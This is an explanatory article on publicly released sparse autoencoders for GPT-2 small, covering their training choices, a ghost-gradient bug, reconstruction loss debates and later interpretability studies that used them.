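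During training, the software keeps a buffer of activations from about 500,000 tokens. It shuffles them, draws batches from them, and refills the buffer whenever half are gone. Neighbouring tokens have related activations, so without shuffling, a batch would contain many near-repeats. Each activation is used only once, and OpenWebText is large enough that training ends before using all of it.

The bias b starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Outliers affect the geometric median less than they affect the average. In some of his SAEs, Bloom found that the trained b was closer to the median than to the average, but he said that starting from the average might have worked just as well.

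Bloom's L1 coefficient can't be compared directly with coefficients from other training code. Commenters who read Bloom's code noticed that it averages the squared error over the 768 coordinates instead of summing it, and also rescales it by the spread of the activations. Braun and colleagues sum the error without rescaling. Their plain SAE at layer 6 has a coefficient of 4/768, or about 0.005, which is some 65 times Bloom's, yet it has more active features per token (69, against 50 for Bloom's layer 6). This count, the L0, is a better basis for comparing the two sets.

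Bloom reports these results in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*:

| Layer | L0 | Live features | Variance explained | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 80.0% | 99.15% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.68 | 83.4% | 98.37% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.80 | 80.0% | 98.07% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.75 | 86.3% | 96.97% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.14 | 97.7% | 95.77% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.61 | 99.7% | 94.90% | 3.45 |
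| 6 | 49.68 | 100% | 93.90% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.29 | 100% | 93.08% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.47 | 100% | 92.57% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 100% | 92.05% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.79 | 100% | 91.12% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 100% | 93.30% | 3.57 |
| GPT-2 small without an SAE | | | | 3.3 |

Layer 0 is the easiest to reconstruct because the stream entering block 0 contains only the token's embedding and position, before any attention or MLP layer has added to it. The SAE there explains 99% of the variance, and about 4,900 of its features, a fifth of the dictionary, are dead. The streams at later layers contain more to represent, and their SAEs have no dead features. L0 also rises with depth until layer 9, although part of the increase may come from using one L1 coefficient for all layers.

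The post's summary gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, but the table gives 12.24. The L1 loss for that layer is 4.58, which rounds to 5, so Bloom may have taken the number from the wrong column. The table is the better source because it has a separate measurement for each layer.

One commenter re-evaluated Bloom's dictionaries for layers 1 and 7 and got matching L0 but slightly lower variance explained. Bloom's code had not subtracted the average activation when computing the variance, which made the total too large and the unexplained share too small. He accepted the correction, recalculated, and got very similar results. The commenter also measured a much higher spliced loss, but on passages longer than the 128-token passages Bloom trained on.

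Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, adds that the SAEs after layer 5 have no dense features, which are frequently active and mostly uninterpretable. It suggests that the later layers might need larger dictionaries. It also warns that "loss recovered" scores make residual-stream SAEs look better than they are, a problem Gao and colleagues also describe.

Bloom's second set, from July 2024, has dictionaries of several widths for layer 8 only. His Hugging Face page lists it as a feature-splitting experiment. Feature splitting is the tendency of a wider dictionary to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones. Users can look for it by comparing the dictionaries in this set.

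### Ghost gradients and the bug

The post originally attributed the low number of dead features largely to a technique called ghost gradients. If the input to a feature's ReLU is negative for every token, the feature's activation is always zero, and so is the slope of the ReLU. The gradient of the reconstruction error is then zero for both the feature's encoder row and its decoder column, so the feature is likely to stay dead for the rest of training.

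Bloom had previously used resampling, which gives dead features new starting values a few times during a run. Each resampling raises the loss sharply, and training has to continue long enough for it to settle. Anthropic described ghost gradients as an alternative in January 2024. In Bloom's version, a feature counts as dead after 5,000 training steps without firing. The software makes a second reconstruction using only the dead features, with exp(z) in place of ReLU(z), and adds a loss term that compares it with x − x̂, the part of the activation that the live features failed to reconstruct. Since exp(z) has a positive slope even where z is negative, training can update a dead feature again, moving it toward representing something the dictionary lacks.

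Within a day of publication, a reader found that the code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead. The effect is clear from a single value of z:

| z = −2 | Value | Slope with respect to z |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, exp(z) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Actual, exp(ReLU(z)) | 1 | 0 |

Because the slope was zero, the extra loss term could not change a dead feature's encoder row. It could still change the decoder column, but that column does not affect whether the feature fires. Every dead feature also had the value 1 on every token, so the term could not train different features to respond to different texts.

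Bloom ran further experiments and concluded that ghost gradients had not worked as intended. After he thought the technique was working, he had cut the dictionaries from about 50,000 features to about 25,000. Smaller dictionaries tend to have fewer dead features, and he had mistakenly credited ghost gradients for the reduction. With the corrected code he got fewer dead features, and he said he would update his library.

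The correction changed the explanation for the results more than the assessment of the SAEs, which Bloom still called "quite good". It matters most to people who want to copy the recipe. Bloom added corrections at the top of the post and in the summary, but a later passage still has the claim that such a low proportion of dead features would be impossible without ghost gradients.

### Is an increase of 0.3 in the loss large?

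Replacing GPT-2 small's activations with the reconstructions from any one of Bloom's SAEs raises the model's loss by 0.02 to 0.27. The increase is largest at layer 11, where the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls by about 24%, compared with about 14% at layer 8.

Bloom described the reconstruction as pretty good. A commenter objected that the 0.3 increase is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, which is nearly seven times as large. That increase comes from splicing in a single SAE. Splicing in all twelve at once might increase the loss by the sum of their individual effects, or by more.

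Another commenter thought the comparison was probably about right but could not be exact, because the Pythia figures come from different text and a different tokenizer. There is also no GPT-2 model smaller than GPT-2 small to compare it with. This commenter proposed attaching SAEs to GPT-2 medium and large and comparing the results with those from the smaller models in the family.

Bloom largely accepted the objection. He said the claim should read "pretty good as compared to our previous results" and that it bothered him that SAEs did not preserve performance better. He had not tried several SAEs at once, though he had seen errors from an early layer propagate to later ones. He compared the problem to DNA sequencing, where a fairly accurate reading of a gene can still have one or two wrong letters, which can kill the bacterium that receives it.

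The commenters then disagreed about whether the loss matters for interpretability. One argued that it matters if the aim is to replace the model's activations completely, but that explaining a narrow task, monitoring or steering doesn't require a complete replacement. The objector replied that success on a narrow task is too easy. For a single token, one "feature" can reconstruct the activation perfectly and explain nothing about other inputs. The objector added that a network has a limited number of parameters, so it presumably reuses general mechanisms across many tasks, and features that only work task by task may have missed them. The other side answered that language models might consist largely of many crude rules, and that the existing account of the John and Mary task generalises fairly well to new sentences.

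A small experiment from the same discussion supports the objector's concern. A commenter kept only the k strongest features in the reconstruction and checked whether an attention head still attended to "Mary" rather than "John", as it normally does. Three features were enough, but more were needed when "Martha" replaced "John". Weak features that seem dispensable in an easy example may matter when the model has to make a finer distinction.

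The loss increase matters less for an ablation that uses the error term, but the features still omit whatever the SAE missed. A user can measure what one feature does, but cannot assume that the active features together account for all the information the model represents at that point.

### OpenAI's two releases

OpenAI's December 2023 set covers the MLP layers. The larger June 2024 release accompanies the TopK paper by Gao and colleagues, who ran their GPT-2 experiments at layer 8 but released SAEs for the whole model. The residual-stream dictionaries have either 32,768 or 131,072 features, as do the attention dictionaries on Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page. The MLP-output dictionary on Neuronpedia's *2-MLP_32K-OAI* page has 32,768 features.

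OpenAI's residual-stream SAEs read `hook_resid_post`, whereas Bloom's read `hook_resid_pre`. To compare the two sets on the same vector, a user has to pair Bloom's layer 8 with OpenAI's layer 7.

Their inputs also differ in scale. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation's 768 numbers and divide the result by its Euclidean length before encoding it. The raw and centred vectors from the loading example, (6, 3, 0) and (3, 0, −3), both become (0.71, 0, −0.71), so these SAEs give the same features whether or not TransformerLens has centred the stream. The software has to reverse the scaling before putting a reconstruction back into the model.

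Normalising also changes what the SAE learns to represent. Squared error grows with the square of an activation's length, so a few very long vectors can dominate the training loss. At layer 6, Braun and colleagues measured lengths of around 3,000 at the first position of a passage, far above those at other positions. After normalisation, the first position has no more weight in the loss than any other.

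Gao and colleagues reduce the number of dead features in two ways. They initialize each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, which keeps more features alive. They also add a loss term resembling ghost gradients. Among the features that have not fired for 10 million tokens, this term selects those with the largest current values (typically 512 features) and trains them to reconstruct the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The term has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to the computation. It eliminated almost all dead features by the end of training.

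Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs for much longer than Bloom did. They trained their baseline ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small for eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens, or 51 billion in total, about 170 times Bloom's 300 million. They found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as the number of features to the power 0.6. Quadrupling the features from 32,768 to 131,072 would therefore take about 2.3 times as many tokens.

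It is uncertain what text OpenAI used to train the released SAEs. Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* page lists OpenWebText, but that entry comes from the configuration of a copy that Bloom converted for SAELens. The same setting determines which text SAELens loads when a user asks for sample activations, as in the example code for *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, so it may not record what OpenAI used. OpenAI created the original WebText and could have trained on that instead. The entry is therefore not reliable enough for studying the influence of training text.

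### Dictionaries for attention and MLP layers

The attention SAEs from Kissane and colleagues let researchers measure how much each of a layer's twelve heads contributes to a feature. For example, some layer 9 features that predict a name come mainly from heads 6 and 9, which Wang and colleagues had identified in their study of the John and Mary task.

Kissane and colleagues used resampling to reduce the number of dead features, but 84% are still dead at layer 11, compared with 5% at layer 4. L0 ranges from 3 to 21. The researchers inspected the first 30 features of each layer and judged between 64% and 100% of the live ones interpretable. This is a small sample of each dictionary, and the researchers were judging SAEs they had trained themselves.

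They report quality as the share of loss recovered, which runs from 76% at layer 8 to 99% at layer 0. These values aren't directly comparable with the scores above 98% that Gao and colleagues criticised, because the scale depends on how much the loss rises when the activations are zeroed. If zeroing one attention layer raised the loss from 3.3 to 3.5, recovering 76% would leave an increase of about 0.05. If zeroing the whole residual stream raised it to 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, recovering 76% would leave an increase of 1.8.

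jacobcd52's MLP dictionaries are ordinary SAEs on the layer's output. To connect a feature before the layer with one after it, a researcher still has to go through 3,072 neurons with their nonlinear functions, and the strength of the connection can change with every input.

With the transcoders from Dunefsky and colleagues, the connection has a simple form. If feature i of an earlier transcoder has the activation fᵢ and the decoder direction dᵢ, its direct contribution to a later transcoder's feature j is

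fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where eⱼ is the encoder row of feature j. The first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed number that one can compute from the weights alone. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 6, the contribution is 3, and with an activation of 2 it is 1. An ablation on one text would reveal only the product. It would not tell the researcher whether other features also feed into feature j on other texts.

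The same method works with GPT-2's token embeddings. Multiplying each embedding by a feature's encoder row shows which tokens directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for mainly Polish surnames. The researchers could see this without reading any example texts. Their method treats the attention pattern as given, so it can trace what information a head moved but cannot explain why the head attended to a particular token.

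Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with several L1 coefficients for each, and tested them on 3.2 million tokens. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the loss by no more than the SAEs did, and often by less. The comparison somewhat favours the transcoders, because the researchers chose the learning rate for them and used it for the SAEs too. In a blind inspection of 50 features of each kind from Pythia 410M, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to show that either kind is more interpretable.

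### Training an SAE on the model's predictions

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct whatever varies in an activation, even if later layers ignore it. Braun and colleagues therefore replaced the reconstruction error with an end-to-end objective. They splice x̂ into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting probabilities for the next token, p̂, with the model's normal probabilities, p:

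KL(p̂, p) + φ Σ f

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The second term is the usual L1 penalty, with coefficient φ. Training updates the SAE's weights but not GPT-2's.

This objective does not require x̂ to resemble x, so the SAE could lead the later layers to the right prediction through computations that the model does not normally perform. The researchers therefore tested a third version, which adds the squared difference between the normal and altered activations at all later layers but still leaves out the error at the SAE's own layer.

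The researchers selected SAEs with similar increases in loss to compare how many features each objective needs:

| Layer | Objective | L0 | Live features | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reconstruction | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Predictions | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Predictions and later activations | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
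| 6 | Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Reconstruction | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | Predictions | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Predictions and later activations | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The end-to-end SAEs need at most about half as many active features per token as ordinary SAEs. More training doesn't seem to close the gap, since neither a wider dictionary nor training on twice as much text noticeably improved the ordinary SAE at layer 6. However, the end-to-end SAEs take two to three and a half times as long to train.

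These SAEs are trained on an objective very close to spliced loss, so their good scores partly reflect their training. Braun and colleagues raise this objection, but argue that performance is the right target because an explanation of a network should account for it. Their measurements of the later activations are a more independent check. Those activations differ far more from the model's normal ones when the SAE is trained only to preserve predictions than when it is trained on ordinary reconstruction. The version with the additional term comes close to the ordinary SAE in the later layers, so it is the safer choice for studying how the model arrives at a prediction.

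Variance explained is a poor measure for either end-to-end version. At layer 6, the predictions-only SAE's outputs average 31% of the original activation's length, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. LayerNorm compensates for much of this shrinkage by rescaling the vector before the next layer uses it, but the reconstruction is still too small relative to what later layers add to the stream.

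An ordinary SAE can use features to represent variation that has little effect on the model's predictions, as a case at layer 10 shows. The activations there vary most along a direction associated with the first position in a passage. The researchers found 593 features in the ordinary SAE that point partly away from this direction, but only two in the SAE trained with the additional term. Replacing this component at every position except the first with values from unrelated text barely changed the model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.01. But the 593 features are less than 2% of the ordinary SAE's live features, so they explain only a small part of the difference between the dictionaries.

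The ordinary and end-to-end SAEs also divide up language differently. At layer 6, the ordinary SAE has separate features for "by" in contexts such as "led by", "issued by" and "killed by", while the end-to-end features respond to "by" or "from" in many contexts. This evidence doesn't establish either version as the correct list of GPT-2's features. Automated explanations scored about equally well for SAEs with a similar L0. For SAEs with a similar loss, the end-to-end version with the additional term scored higher at layers 2 and 6, but not detectably higher at layer 10, in samples of about 200 features from each dictionary.

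### Larger GPT-2 models and other model families

Every set in the first table is for GPT-2 small. There seems to be no comparable public collection for GPT-2 medium, large or XL, although individual researchers may have trained SAEs on them. OpenAI's automated explanations from 2023 covered GPT-2 XL, but they describe the model's own neurons, so that work did not require training a dictionary.

Bloom's recipe would take considerably more compute for the largest model. An expansion factor of 32 gives 51,200 features per layer for GPT-2 XL, or about 2.5 million over 48 layers, compared with 295,000 for all of GPT-2 small. Until someone trains SAEs for the larger GPT-2 models, they can't be compared with smaller ones without SAEs, as the commenter proposed. The comparison would be useful because the four models share a tokenizer and a training text.

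Other model families have more systematic coverage than GPT-2. Pythia is the closest to GPT-2 in size. Public dictionaries exist for its 70-million-parameter model, and its developers trained all the Pythia models on a public text collection, so SAE makers can use the same text instead of guessing at a substitute. Google's Gemma Scope covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 does the same for the newer Gemma 3 family. Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, is a suite for Qwen models.

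Llama Scope is the clearest example of how a planned suite differs from the GPT-2 collection. It contains 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four kinds (residual stream, attention output, MLP output and transcoders) at each of 32 layers and at two widths. Researchers can study how features change with depth or width by comparing dictionaries from the same series. On GPT-2 small, Bloom's and OpenAI's residual-stream sets differ in width, design, scaling, context length and probably the amount of training, so any of these could explain a difference between them. However, a feature that appears in both sets has been found with two quite different training setups, a check that a single suite cannot provide.

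## What the public resources saved, and what outsiders did with them

Retraining Bloom's twelve SAEs on a rented graphics card would cost about $18, based on figures in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. In early 2024, Bloom needed 20 hours to train one SAE with about 50,000 features, at an estimated cost of about $10 on an A6000, a professional card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Soon afterwards, he trained an SAE of the size he released in 3 hours, which would cost about $1.50 at the same hourly rate.

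| Training run | Tokens | Hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's earlier SAE, about 50,000 features | 1 billion | 20 | $10 | Bloom's figures |
| One SAE of the released size, 24,576 features | 300 million | 3 | $1.50 | Bloom's hours, same rate |
| All twelve released SAEs | 300 million each | 36 | $18 | Calculated |
| One SAE of that size with a much longer run | 51 billion | 510 | $255 | Calculated at Bloom's speed |

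Gao and colleagues used 51 billion tokens, the figure in the table, for their baseline SAEs on GPT-2 small. At that token count, a set of twelve would cost about $3,000, so Bloom's set is cheap partly because he stopped training early.

Bloom's own speed-up has a similar explanation. The newer SAEs had half as many features and were trained on three-tenths as much text. If training time is proportional to both, it should fall by a factor of 6.7, which matches the drop from 20 hours to 3. Bloom could apparently have trained SAEs this quickly from the start if he had known that fewer features and less text would be enough.

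Downloading the autoencoders therefore saves users very little money, but it spares them work and the need for know-how. Bloom wrote that avoiding dead and dense features at the same time had "felt like a bit of an art form", because a weaker sparsity penalty keeps more features alive but also encourages dense ones. The $18 figure excludes the runs that taught him this, as well as debugging. The faulty ghost gradients show how easily an experienced person can misread a training run that seems to have gone well.

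Generating dashboards was a bigger obstacle than training the SAEs. The twelve SAEs have 294,912 features in total. At release, Bloom offered dashboards for all the features of layers 2 and 10 and the first 5,000 of layer 5, or about 18% of the total, and said he was still making the generation code more efficient. Neuronpedia has since published dashboards for all the features. Someone who retrained the SAEs would get new features with new index numbers, and would have to generate every dashboard and explanation again.

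Larger models change this balance because their SAEs cost more to train. There seems to be no public cost record like Bloom's for them, but their sizes allow a rough estimate. Llama 3.1 8B has a dimension of 4,096, so an SAE with the same expansion factor has 131,072 features and about 1.07 billion parameters, 28 times as many as one of Bloom's. The language model itself is about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small. If the cost grows by a factor between 28 and 65, one SAE trained on 300 million tokens would cost $40 to $100. Training one for each of the 32 layers would cost $1,400 to $3,100, and Llama Scope has eight times as many SAEs (256).

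Memory is the other limit. Training usually stores four numbers per parameter (the parameter, its gradient and two running averages). That takes about 17 gigabytes for the larger SAE and 0.6 for one of Bloom's. The language model needs about 16 more. An ordinary home graphics card could train Bloom's SAEs but not these, so for models of this size a free download saves money as well as effort.

Researchers can now answer many questions without running a model themselves. Neuronpedia's search, test field and steering need "no setup and no GPU", and other programs can use them through an API. The site also draws attribution graphs, diagrams that partly show which features led the model to a particular output. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote the underlying library, and Decode Research, the organisation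 behind Neuronpedia, built it into the site. Neuronpedia started with GPT-2, but new tools no longer come to that model first, and the announcement's examples use Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

### Days and months in a circle

Experiments that go beyond single features usually still require running the model, and several groups ran such experiments with Bloom's SAEs within months of the release. Engels, Michaud and three colleagues, all at MIT, asked in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) whether a model needs more than one direction to represent some things. They used Bloom's SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and trained their own for three layers of Mistral 7B, a larger model.

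A model could naturally place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, because Sunday leads back to Monday. An SAE could represent the circle with two features at right angles, but it would often need both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Learning one feature for each day incurs a smaller penalty. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so features that belong to the same circle should resemble one another.

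To search the dictionaries, the researchers grouped features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations using only one group's features and looked at the resulting points two dimensions at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle.

A round shape alone does not prove that the two dimensions belong together. Latitude and longitude, for example, fill a plane but are separate quantities. The researchers therefore defined a representation as irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They measured both properties for 1,000 groups. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. These ranks are better support for the definition than for the search, because the researchers had already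 picked out the three circles by eye. The ranks also depend on how one combines the two measures. An alternative method ranked months 105th.

GPT-2 small was unsuitable for testing whether a model uses the circle. The researchers posed 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 about months.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
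| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Guessing at random | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 small has the circles but does no better than chance on the task, so the researchers ran the causal experiments on the other two models. They moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. For most of these tests, they fitted the circle directly to the model's activations. In a separate test in layer 8 of Mistral, they used the plane from their own SAE, which worked nearly as well. It shifted the scores by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the directly fitted circle. When they applied both circles to layer 6 without refitting them, the SAE's plane still shifted the scores by 2.32, while the effect of the directly fitted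 circle almost disappeared.

The finding about Mistral and Llama is thus much stronger than the one about GPT-2. Engels and colleagues used Bloom's SAEs to work out where to look, but the proof came from models for which they had to train their own SAEs. They also could not explain why they had found so few interpretable shapes of this kind. Their paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

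### Whether SAE errors are worse than noise

Wes Gurnee, one of the MIT researchers, had meanwhile used Bloom's SAEs to study their errors. In March 2024 he replaced activations x in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions x̂, and compared the effect with that of substituting a random point at the same distance from x. If the SAE errors were harmless, x̂ should change the model's predictions no more than the random point. Over 2 million tokens, x̂ changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was lower, at 0.9 to 1.7.

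Seven months later, Daniel Lee of Harvard Medical School and Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the result and largely explained it in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Their explanation was that real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, whereas Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. If, for illustration, nearly all of the variation lay in 50 of the 768 dimensions, a random error would have only about 7% of its squared length there, and would mostly disturb directions that the model rarely uses.

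For a fairer comparison with SAE errors, Lee and Heimersheim changed how the random errors were made. Earlier work had moved an activation towards an unrelated one, but this also subtracts the original activation, which they found accounts for much of the damage. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same averages and correlations. Against this baseline, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6 they did about as much damage as the random errors, though the comparison varied between layers for reasons the researchers could not explain.

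This shows that SAE errors are no more harmful than realistic random errors, but an SAE that kept what the model uses and dropped only what it ignores should do less damage than that. The errors are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which examined reconstruction error in general, found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same contexts as smaller ones. Gurnee was probably right that the errors are systematic, though his measure overstated the harm they do.

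The reverse experiment is to build activations out of features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that a simple "bag" of SAE features does not behave like a real activation. A real activation is surrounded by a plateau, a region where small changes hardly affect the output. Choosing features with realistic statistics and angles brought the artificial activations closer to real ones, but they still lacked the plateau. This suggests that a list of active features leaves out something about how they relate to each other.

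### Attention outputs and the word "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then released them publicly. The two lead researchers and Bloom, a co-author, were independent researchers. Their supervisors, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind and had also mentored Bloom's original project, so people outside the large laboratories did most of the work with advice from inside one. The team relied on a public resource, Neuronpedia, which hosted their SAEs and, by their account, helped them interpret features quickly.

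They used the SAEs to settle a question that Wang and colleagues had left open about the John and Mary sentence. In the earlier account, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on a "positional signal" about where the repeated name first stood. Later heads use it to turn attention away from John and towards Mary. It was unclear whether the signal was the name's place in the sentence or the distance between its two occurrences.

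Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output at layer 5 with its SAE features plus the error term, then zeroed one feature at a time and measured how far the score for "Mary" fell relative to "John". Three features made a notable difference. According to their dashboards, all three fire on a repeated word that had earlier appeared just before or after "and". This suggested that the model records only which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

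The researchers then tested the idea without using the SAEs. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from altered prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Share of the Mary–John difference that remained |
|---|---|
| New names, filler text at the start and between the two occurrences, same side of "and" | 93% |
| "and" replaced with "alongside", nothing else changed | 43% |

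On this scale, setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. The first prompt shares almost nothing with the original except the name's position relative to "and", yet the model behaves nearly as before. The 43% is harder to interpret. It cannot come mainly from information about the particular names, because removing that information in the other test lost only 7%. Perhaps "alongside" has some of the same effect as "and". The evidence still clearly favours the new account over absolute position or distance. The researchers also credit Keith Wynroe with independently making related observations.

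The SAEs were also useful for studying attention heads. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Robert Krzyzanowski inspected the ten features to which the head contributed most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of heads do more than one job. The estimate relies on judging a few features per head by eye, and some of those features may be artefacts of the SAE. The researchers checked one case independently. Head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10, counting both from zero) had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses, and switching it off harmed both tasks more than switching off any other head in its layer.

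A comparison of two heads in layer 5 has better support. Both are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to "B" after "A B … A". It had been unclear why a model would need several. SAE features suggested that head 5.1 works mainly when at least two previous tokens match, while head 5.5 needs only one. To test this, the researchers took real text with a longer match and changed a token so that only one previous token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected continuation fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The conclusion does not depend on the SAEs being accurate, because they only supplied the hypothesis.

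It may not carry over to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. The mechanism there seems more complicated.

### Features that fire together

An explanation of a single feature is easier to trust if the feature works independently of others. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested whether features do so in the summer of 2024, as part of PIBBSS, a research programme that funded the work. Clarke had been a postdoctoral researcher in cancer biology at University College London. They used Bloom's published SAEs for GPT-2 small, including seven for layer 8 with widths from 768 to 49,152, and Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for a second model.

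If two features are independent and each fires on one token in a hundred, they should fire together on one token in ten thousand. The researchers counted how often pairs of features actually fired together. They also divided the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does, because very common features would otherwise seem related to everything. For example, if one feature fires on 100 tokens, another on 50 and both on 30, the score is 30/120, or 0.25. They then dropped the weaker links until no connected group had more than 200 features.

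Most features turned out to be on their own. A small fraction formed groups, which were fewer and smaller in wider dictionaries.

One group of eight features at layer 0 includes one for each day of the week. GPT-2 has separate tokens for day names such as "Monday" with and without a space in front, and the eighth feature, 8838, fires alongside the feature for the right day when the space is missing. This role is hard to guess from feature 8838's Neuronpedia dashboard, where it looks like a second Tuesday feature because "Tuesday" activates it most strongly. A similar group covers every month except May, whose feature is outside the group.

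The days also form a ring, as they did for Engels and colleagues, but here the ring consists of several concentric circles that separate the versions with and without a space. Both groups used Bloom's SAEs, so the Mistral and Llama results are better evidence than this agreement that the ring does not depend on his training choices.

Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. At layer 8, five features respond to different uses of "how". A clear question, such as "How did you guys meet?", mostly activates one of them, while "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activates several. The researchers suggest that such mixed activations might reveal a model's uncertainty about a word's meaning, but they did not test this by changing the activations. They found their examples by looking for groups that made sense, so the examples do not show how common such groups are.

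Clarke and colleagues also suggest that small dictionaries may create some of the groups. A small SAE may have room only for "red" and "circle", which must fire together on a red circle, while a larger one has room for a separate "red circle" feature. If so, the combination reflects the SAE more than GPT-2. *Broken Latents* took up the question in toy models, where the researcher knows the true features. It studied absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights seemed to avoid absorption in earlier toy experiments, but they did not avoid it when the dictionary had fewer features than the toy model. This result is consistent with the suggestion about small dictionaries but does not confirm it for GPT-2.

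### GPT-2 dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the GPT-2 SAEs, increasingly alongside other resources. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) aims to describe attention features by rules that relate them to features of the input. The researchers took the input features from Bloom's free residual-stream SAEs, which saved them about half of the preparation. The published attention SAEs cover a whole layer at once and did not suit the question, so the researchers followed the recipe of Kissane and colleagues to train a separate SAE for each attention head, with 2,048 features and 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

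In 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* described Bloom's set as the "de-facto reference release" for GPT-2 small. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026) used the set for layers 4, 6, 8 and 10, alongside SAEs for six other models from four families. Its Mistral SAEs came from Engels and colleagues, who had started their work with a free dictionary and trained the Mistral SAEs for their experiments with days and months.

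The same month, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used 96 GPT-2 SAEs, in two widths at four hook points in each of twelve layers, to look for redundant features and for features with several hidden meanings. Outsiders are unlikely to have trained 96 SAEs for one part of one paper, so the public resources allowed a larger analysis.

The paper also shows a drawback of using public SAEs. Users can misidentify the design, which people who train their own SAEs would hardly do. The paper calls its SAEs the "JBloom" family and describes them as standard ReLU SAEs, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained them with TopK, and Bloom only converted them for SAELens. It also places `resid_post` after the attention half of the block, though in TransformerLens the name refers to the stream leaving the whole block. These may be only slips in an appendix. But if the code also treated the SAEs as ReLU, every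 feature with a positive value would count as active instead of only the k largest, and measurements of redundancy would change.

### Who uses the tools and who pays for them

Figures on use are scarce and mostly indirect. On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, a supporter of TransformerLens counted over 500 public code repositories that depend on the library. Some come from Meta, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, so not all users are outsiders or beginners. The supporter was arguing for a grant, and the count does not separate active research from abandoned exercises.

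Lin reported how much data Neuronpedia held in 2025, but not how many people used the site. It now also has 8.6 million ordinary MLP neurons from 10 models. The 10,000 explanations from the original game show that people took part, but they were about GPT-2's neurons and came before the SAEs. None of these figures shows how many people have learned something from studying a feature in Bloom's dictionaries.

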